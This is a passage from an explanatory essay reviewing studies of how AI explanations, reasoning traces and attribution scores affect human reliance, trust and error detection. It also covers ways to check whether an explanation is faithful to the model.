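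Current chatbots often show users some version of the reasoning that came before an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people spot mistakes. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five groups, and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and people earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

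| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table only partly supports this. People accepted more right answers when they saw R1's reasoning, but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and the two-sided version lowered it by seven.

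Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even if we treat every judgement as independent, differences of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance. After seeing the two-sided argument, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is promising, but the experiment was too small to establish either effect.

When people found R1's reasoning helpful, it led them to accept 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Reasoning that looked poor may have been a useful warning about the answer.

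### When people check the explanation

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people choose whether to over-rely on a model, depending on how much effort it takes to check its advice and how much they stand to gain. Across five studies, they found that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used explanations more when they stood to gain more from a right answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) describe the argument and the evidence for it in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*.

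One way to put the idea is that checking is worth the effort when

p × s × b > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the chance that checking reveals the mistake and leads to the right answer, b is the benefit of being right, and c is the cost of checking in time and effort. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering c or raising s. If it does neither, it may be sensible to ignore it and accept the advice.

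People may have little to gain from checking a model's answers. In the hotel experiment, participants earned a bonus of two cents for each correct answer, and the model was wrong 13% of the time. Catching every mistake would have earned them only about a quarter of a cent more per review on average (0.13 × 2 cents). The exam experiment paid much more for catching mistakes, since half the answers were wrong and each correct judgement earned 25 cents. But most participants could not work through the problems themselves, so checking was unlikely to reveal a mistake.

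The account also explains why some faithful explanations don't help people catch mistakes. A heat map that highlights the eyes shows which part of the face the model used, but people still have to judge whether the person is 35 or 50. Buçinca and colleagues' pictures of similar meals, such as the sweet potato fries that revealed the churro mistake, were much easier to check.

Sources and contradictions can also make answers easier to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanations were inconsistent.

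An explanation can be easy to understand without helping people check the AI's advice. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared advice alone with advice that came with important features, similar examples or both. None of the explanations improved people's reliance on the AI. Those that included examples increased reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. People may have understood the examples without being able to use them to tell whether the advice was right.

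A quick check can also mislead people when the explanation is bad. Casolin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Example pictures that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. Participants may have decided whether to trust the suggestion by simply checking whether the examples matched it, which fails when the examples are wrong.

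Checking an explanation may not reveal that it is false about the model. In the loan case, confirming the debt ratio would not have shown that religion had affected the decision. The account of Vasconcelos and colleagues explains when people will catch a wrong answer, but an unfaithful explanation can still pass such a check.

Overreliance is also harder to measure than it looks. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have made the same mistake without the AI. To separate the two, researchers can ask for people's own answers first and then see whether they change them. Casolin and colleagues describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that use this design:

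- The first is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one.
- The second is the share of cases in which people keep their own right answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

Suppose a person starts with ten wrong answers for which the AI's advice is right, and switches to the AI's answer in six. The person also starts with five right answers for which the AI is wrong, and keeps two. This person accepts good advice 60% of the time and resists bad advice 40% of the time. An overall accuracy score would not show that the person gives in to bad advice more often than not. When Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations that showed important features, people accepted good advice more often, but the rate at which they resisted bad advice did not change significantly.

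### Knowledge and difficulty

People who know a subject can check the advice against what they already know, so they depend less on the explanation. Consistent with this, Fan and colleagues found that people distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when they relied on their own knowledge. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly were more susceptible to the persuasive explanations. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar differences among programmers, with experts able to find and correct mistakes in AI-written code while novices often struggled.

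Knowledge also changes how useful an explanation is. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem.

| What participants said about the problem | Judged correctly, answer only | Judged correctly, with R1's reasoning | Judged correctly, with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| They knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| They might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
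| They could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

Both kinds of explanation seemed to help with unfamiliar problems and to hurt with familiar ones. Few participants already knew an answer, so the figures in the top row are especially uncertain. But the pattern is plausible, because someone who knows the answer has little to gain from an argument and might be talked out of a correct judgement.

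People also depend more on the explanation when the task is difficult. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, average trust in wrong answers was 4.8 on questions of medium difficulty, 4.7 on hard ones, and about a point lower on easy ones. People probably knew enough to reject a wrong answer to an easy question, however persuasive the AI's explanation was.

Difficult tasks do not always lead to overreliance, though. Difficulty makes advice harder to check, but it also makes answering alone harder, so people have more reason to use any available help. Casolin and colleagues cite evidence that people will wait longer for AI advice on more difficult tasks. An explanation should therefore help most when the question is hard to answer but the explanation makes the answer easy to check. If the explanation is as hard to follow as the question is to answer, people may accept the advice without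 checking it.

### Is it faithfulness or persuasiveness?

None of these experiments compared faithful and misleading explanations that people found equally convincing. Random highlights are less faithful than real ones, but they also look less sensible, because they can fall on words such as "the" or on an empty wall. People followed the hotel model slightly more with real highlights, possibly because those highlights looked more sensible. Papenmeier and colleagues recognised this problem and left it to future research to test explanations that look meaningful but do not reflect the model.

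The heat maps from the wrong model in the age experiment come closest to such a test. They misrepresented the model that gave the advice, but they often covered the face, and people rated them almost as reasonable as the faithful maps (5.1 against 5.4 out of 7). People's average error was half a year larger with them, but the difference was not significant. Faithfulness therefore had little or no detectable effect here, although even the faithful maps were not much use.

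There is better evidence that an explanation can convince people without being faithful. In the exam experiment, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments for R1's answers without access to how R1 had reached them. Yet in 83% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for R1's own written reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

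The other experiments with written explanations did not test faithfulness. Spitzer and colleagues checked GPT-4o's explanations against architectural facts, not against how GPT-4o had recognised the buildings, so even the correct explanations may have been unfaithful. Fan and colleagues produced their persuasive explanations by giving a model an answer, right or wrong, and instructing it to justify that answer. Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were but did not measure whether they matched GPT-4o's reasons.

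Faithfulness has little direct effect on a single decision, presumably because people can't see it, only what the explanation claims and how well argued it is. Faithfulness can still help indirectly if people recognise a model's bad reasons as bad. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may then expose the mistake, as in the sweet potato fries example, while a misleading one would hide it behind a better-sounding reason. But the real highlights in the hotel experiment did not clearly help people reject the model's mistakes, and the faithful highlights in the tweet experiment may even have led people to accept more of them.

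Separating the effects of faithfulness and persuasiveness would require a version of Pando with human participants. Researchers would plant rules in models, then give participants the models' advice with true and false explanations that other people had rated as equally convincing. The rules would have to fail in ways that participants could recognise from a true explanation. Otherwise, even a faithful explanation would give them no reason to reject the advice.

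## When should a user rely on an explanation, and how can it be checked?

Trusting a model's explanations helps users on average when enough of them are faithful that the gains outweigh the losses from the misleading ones. In theory, a user who knows how many are faithful can always choose the better option, trusting them or ignoring them, and never loses by seeing them. Users rarely know this, and reading the explanations more carefully does little to help them find out. They learn more by checking an explanation against the model's other answers, its answers to edited inputs or its attribution scores.

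### When trusting pays

Suppose a user predicts a model's answers correctly 70% of the time without explanations, 90% of the time when trusting a faithful one and 50% of the time when trusting a misleading one. If a share p of the explanations are faithful, a user who trusts all of them will be right this percentage of the time:

90p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 40p

The user scores above 70% only if more than half of the explanations are faithful. For example, the score is 82% when 80% are faithful and 62% when 30% are.

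A user who knows p but can't tell which explanations are faithful should trust them all when p is above one half and ignore them otherwise. This user never scores below 70%. A user loses eight points at p = 30% only by overestimating how reliable the explanations are. A user who makes the opposite mistake and ignores explanations that are 80% faithful gives up 12 points.

More generally, if a faithful explanation gains the user G points and a misleading one loses L, trusting pays when

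p > L / (G + L)

The idea that an ideal user cannot lose comes from the theory of the value of information. Let a be the user's choice, s the truth, u(a, s) the payoff and v the explanation. Then

average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)] ≥ max over a of E(u(a, s))

The left side is the best average payoff a user can get with the explanation, and the right side is the best they can get without it. The left side can't be smaller, because the user can always ignore the explanation.

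This argument assumes that users know how explanations relate to the truth and can ignore the useless ones. People who saw random highlights in the hotel experiment apparently failed to ignore them. p also has to be the share for the kind of case at hand. If a model's explanations are good for routine decisions and bad for surprising ones, its overall record is a poor guide to the surprising ones.

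### The break-even point in Pando

The same calculation works for Pando, where true explanations raised the agents' held-out accuracy by 8.8 points and false ones lowered it by 1.9. Explanations therefore raise accuracy on average if more than about 18% of them are true (1.9 / (8.8 + 1.9)). For field F1, true explanations raised the score by 20.4 points and false ones lowered it by 8.0, so the threshold is about 28%. Zhong and colleagues do not report these thresholds, which are calculated here from their averages.

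The thresholds are very uncertain. If the averages are independent, the 90% range is zero to about 40% for accuracy and about 10% to 42% for field F1. The accuracy range includes zero because false explanations may not have lowered accuracy at all.

The thresholds also apply only to language-model agents that could check explanations against ten of the model's real answers. For a person who sees a single decision and would have to give up a good guess of their own, the threshold could be at least as high as in the invented example.

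### How much could an explanation add?

So far, the gain from a faithful explanation has been taken as given. Guo and colleagues offer a way to estimate how large it could be in a decision task, using three quantities:

- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information in the case than with only the overall odds.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that improvement that people's own decisions do not already capture.
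- The behavioural value is the change in people's results when they see the explanation. It can be negative.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for one that finds none and 0.5 for not ordering one. An ideal decision-maker who knew only the overall odds would score about 0.5. Information about each patient would add about 0.12, but the explanations they tested added little on their own to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. These "doctors" were a set of rules applied to radiology reports, so the example illustrates the method and is not evidence about real doctors.

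The framework can show in advance that an explanation is unlikely to help. In the experiment on book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements captured, and they barely changed accuracy. Researchers could have learned this from a small pilot without explanations. Guo and colleagues also cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

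### Can people spot a misleading explanation by reading it?

Users who could recognise misleading explanations would not need to know how common they were. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested a related skill. Its 80 participants, all with university degrees, read the reasoning that two models had written while solving simple maths problems. In each of 50 questions, they picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had found the answer by deleting the earlier sentences one at a time and having the model write the later sentence again.

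People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. People with a scientific background or experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options restated the numbers in the problem, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began the next one by considering what to find first.

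As this example suggests, deleting a sentence can change what the model writes next without changing its calculation or its answer. The test is therefore harder than identifying what drove the final answer, and probably less important to a user. Still, the results suggest that the sentences that look important to a reader may not be the ones that influenced the model. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (38%) than on Qwen3-32B's (21%), but with only about 25 questions for each model.

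Many people seem to make that assumption. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that many participants thought ChatGPT's responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Some took a step-by-step layout or a citation as a sign of this. The paper argues that nobody can reliably judge faithfulness without access to a model's internals. That seems right for someone who can only read the text, but too pessimistic for someone who can try new inputs, as in the loan experiment.

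*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026) tested more directly whether people can recognise faithful explanations, but the evidence is weak. Eight people rated explanations of 100 hate-speech classifications, and their ratings of faithfulness barely correlated with the thesis's measure of it. That measure was based on words that human annotators had marked as important, which may not be the words the model used.

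Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of two simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it supported and one it gave no information about. Feature-importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundary were the easiest to understand but led to the most unsupported conclusions. People who drew these conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

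For example, a lender might correctly tell an applicant that $5,000 less debt would have secured the loan. This is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, but the applicant might misread it as meaning that debt was the most important factor.

### Do prompts to think first help?

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which are measures meant to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance, though people found the most effective ones frustrating (cited in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

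In the 2021 experiment, people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation and was right three times in four. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, these obstacles reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles restored only about half of the accuracy that people lost by using the AI. Across all the meals, people did about equally well with the obstacles (57%) and without them (56%), which suggests that the obstacles also made people slightly less likely to follow good advice.

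Later tests found a similar trade-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The advice came unaltered, with a warning to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as guidance that did not state the answer. The altered versions reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the warning helped people rely on the right advice, and only on the logic questions. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice.

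Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts about an AI's plans for writing tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. People asked to identify the assumptions behind a plan accepted flawed work less often than people asked what would happen if a step changed, but neither group differed significantly from people given no prompt. An analysis that adjusted for the task and participants' traits linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt, so it is unclear whether that prompt helped. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, although it did not reduce overreliance.

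Withholding part of an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 474 people, who either looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. People relied on wrong suggestions less with partial explanations than with none, and least with full explanations. Full explanations probably make mistakes easy to find in tasks like these, which fits the argument in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

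All these experiments measured whether people caught bad advice, not whether they caught explanations that misdescribed the model. There is less reason to expect extra thought to help people catch false explanations, because that usually requires more information about the model.

### Three ways to check

An imperfect check can still be useful. In the invented example where only 30% of explanations are faithful, suppose that 80% of the faithful ones and 20% of the misleading ones pass a check. A user who trusts only the explanations that pass will be right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for trusting every explanation and 70% for trusting none. The check also lowers the break-even point from 50% of explanations being faithful to 20%.

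| Compare the explanation with | Access needed | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's other answers | Several inputs and the model's answers to them | A stated rule that does not match the model's behaviour | A false rule that fits by chance, or whose field usually changes together with the real one |
| Its answers to edited inputs | The ability to submit new inputs, preferably several times each | A stated factor that has no effect, or an omitted one that does | Factors that nobody thinks to edit, or that matter only in combination |
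| Attribution scores | For gradient methods, the model's weights and activations | An influential part of the input that the explanation omits | Causes that match no particular words, and any errors in the scores |

The easiest check is to compare an explanation with answers the model has already given. Ten random answers will usually expose a false one-field rule, as the arithmetic for Pando showed, but real records are rarely random. If every used car in the sample is also cheap, a user cannot tell from the answers whether the model's rule is about condition or price. The check also works only when the explanation makes a claim about more than one case. "I rejected this car because it is used" may describe one path through a longer rule, so a used car that the model accepts does not prove the explanation false.

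Editing inputs can separate the effects of factors that usually occur together. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses such edits to measure faithfulness, comparing the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. The comparison can also show how an explanation is unfaithful, for example by leaving out one kind of factor. Editing can create unrealistic cases, so Mayne and colleagues used pairs of similar real records instead.

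Both of these checks become harder when a model answers inconsistently. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time, two runs of an unchanged input will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A single changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to run both versions many times. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so the test should use the same prompt that produced the decision being explained.

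When a user doesn't know what an explanation left out, attribution scores can suggest which factor to test. They are less suitable for drawing a final conclusion.

### When the explanation and the scores disagree

Suppose a car-buying model rejects a black used car and gives colour as the reason, but an attribution method scores the car's condition highest. Suppose also that 70% of the model's explanations are faithful, and that the highest-scoring field disagrees with 20% of faithful explanations and 90% of misleading ones. After a disagreement, the chance that the explanation is faithful is

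(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 34%

The disagreement has made the explanation doubtful, but it would still be right about one time in three. Two edits can provide better evidence.

| Change only black to white | Change only used to new | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still rejected | Accepted | Condition drove the decision, and the explanation was misleading |
| Accepted | Still rejected | Colour drove the decision, and the scores were misleading |
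| Accepted | Accepted | Both mattered, and the explanation was incomplete |
| Still rejected | Still rejected | Either colour or condition is enough for a rejection, or something else caused it |

In the last case, the user could change both fields together. If the model then accepts the car, either field alone was enough to cause a rejection. If it still rejects the car, the user should look at other fields.

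Even the result in the top row applies only to cars like this one. Colour might affect the model's output for new cars but not for used ones, so the user should repeat the colour test on a new car before concluding that colour never matters.

The disagreement would also have been weaker evidence if price had scored highest, because in Pando, RelP often gave price a high score in models that ignored price. A user should therefore compare a field's score with the score that field usually gets, if that is known.

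### How attribution scores can mislead

A basic test of an attribution method, mentioned earlier, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and check that the scores change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it in 2018. A heat map that just traces the outlines of objects would fail, however sensible it looked. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because scores can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong factor.

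Someone can also manipulate the scores on purpose. One common target is SHAP, a method that scores each feature by how much fixing its value changes the model's average output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020) on fooling methods such as LIME and SHAP. A lender could use such techniques to make a biased model look fair. A company's scores for its own model are therefore weaker evidence than scores from an independent auditor with direct access to the model.

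Explanations have limits even when nobody cheats. According to Günther and colleagues, Bilodeau and colleagues showed in 2024 that attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings. Günther and colleagues developed this into a theory for models that use tables of data. They call an explanation of one answer uninformative if it does not narrow down how the model could answer other inputs.

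A gradient is provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because it gives only the slope at one point and the function can bend immediately afterwards. For example, f(x) = −x and g(x) = −x + 100x² both have the value 0 and the slope −1 at x = 0, but at x = 0.1, f is −0.1 and g is 0.9. If positive values mean yes and negative values mean no, the two models give opposite answers very close to the point where their explanations were identical.

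The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the function is fairly smooth. If the function's second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, its value at x = 0.1 must lie within 0.005 of −0.1, which rules out g. Similarly, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Collecting explanations for a limited number of other cases does not solve the problem for complex models.

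This partly answers the negative results by identifying conditions under which attribution can work. It is also consistent with the success of gradient methods in Pando, where no rule was deeper than four tests, although the theorems do not cover RelP or language models. The theorems describe what a user can be certain of in the worst case, and a real model may be much smoother than the worst case. But a user needs evidence of that smoothness from outside the explanation, for example from testing nearby inputs.

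*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features usually change together, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. For example, training a house-price model twice may produce two models with almost identical predictions, one relying mostly on floor area and the other mostly on the number of rooms.

Retraining a model often seems to change which feature an explanation ranks highest. When models were retrained with a different random seed, SHAP's top-ranked feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. The scores were not necessarily wrong, since each model may have relied on a different feature. An auditor who has checked one version of a model should therefore repeat the check after retraining, even if the new version makes nearly the same predictions.

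### How practitioners check explanations

Many people who use explanation methods professionally have no established way to check them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. When asked what challenges they had faced, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Only 12% had tested their explanations in a user study.

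The most common check, also reported by 44%, was comparing explanations with expert knowledge. This can reveal that a model relies on something absurd, but it mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible. A lending expert would probably have accepted the explanation that cited the applicant's debt ratio, because debt is a sensible reason to reject a loan.
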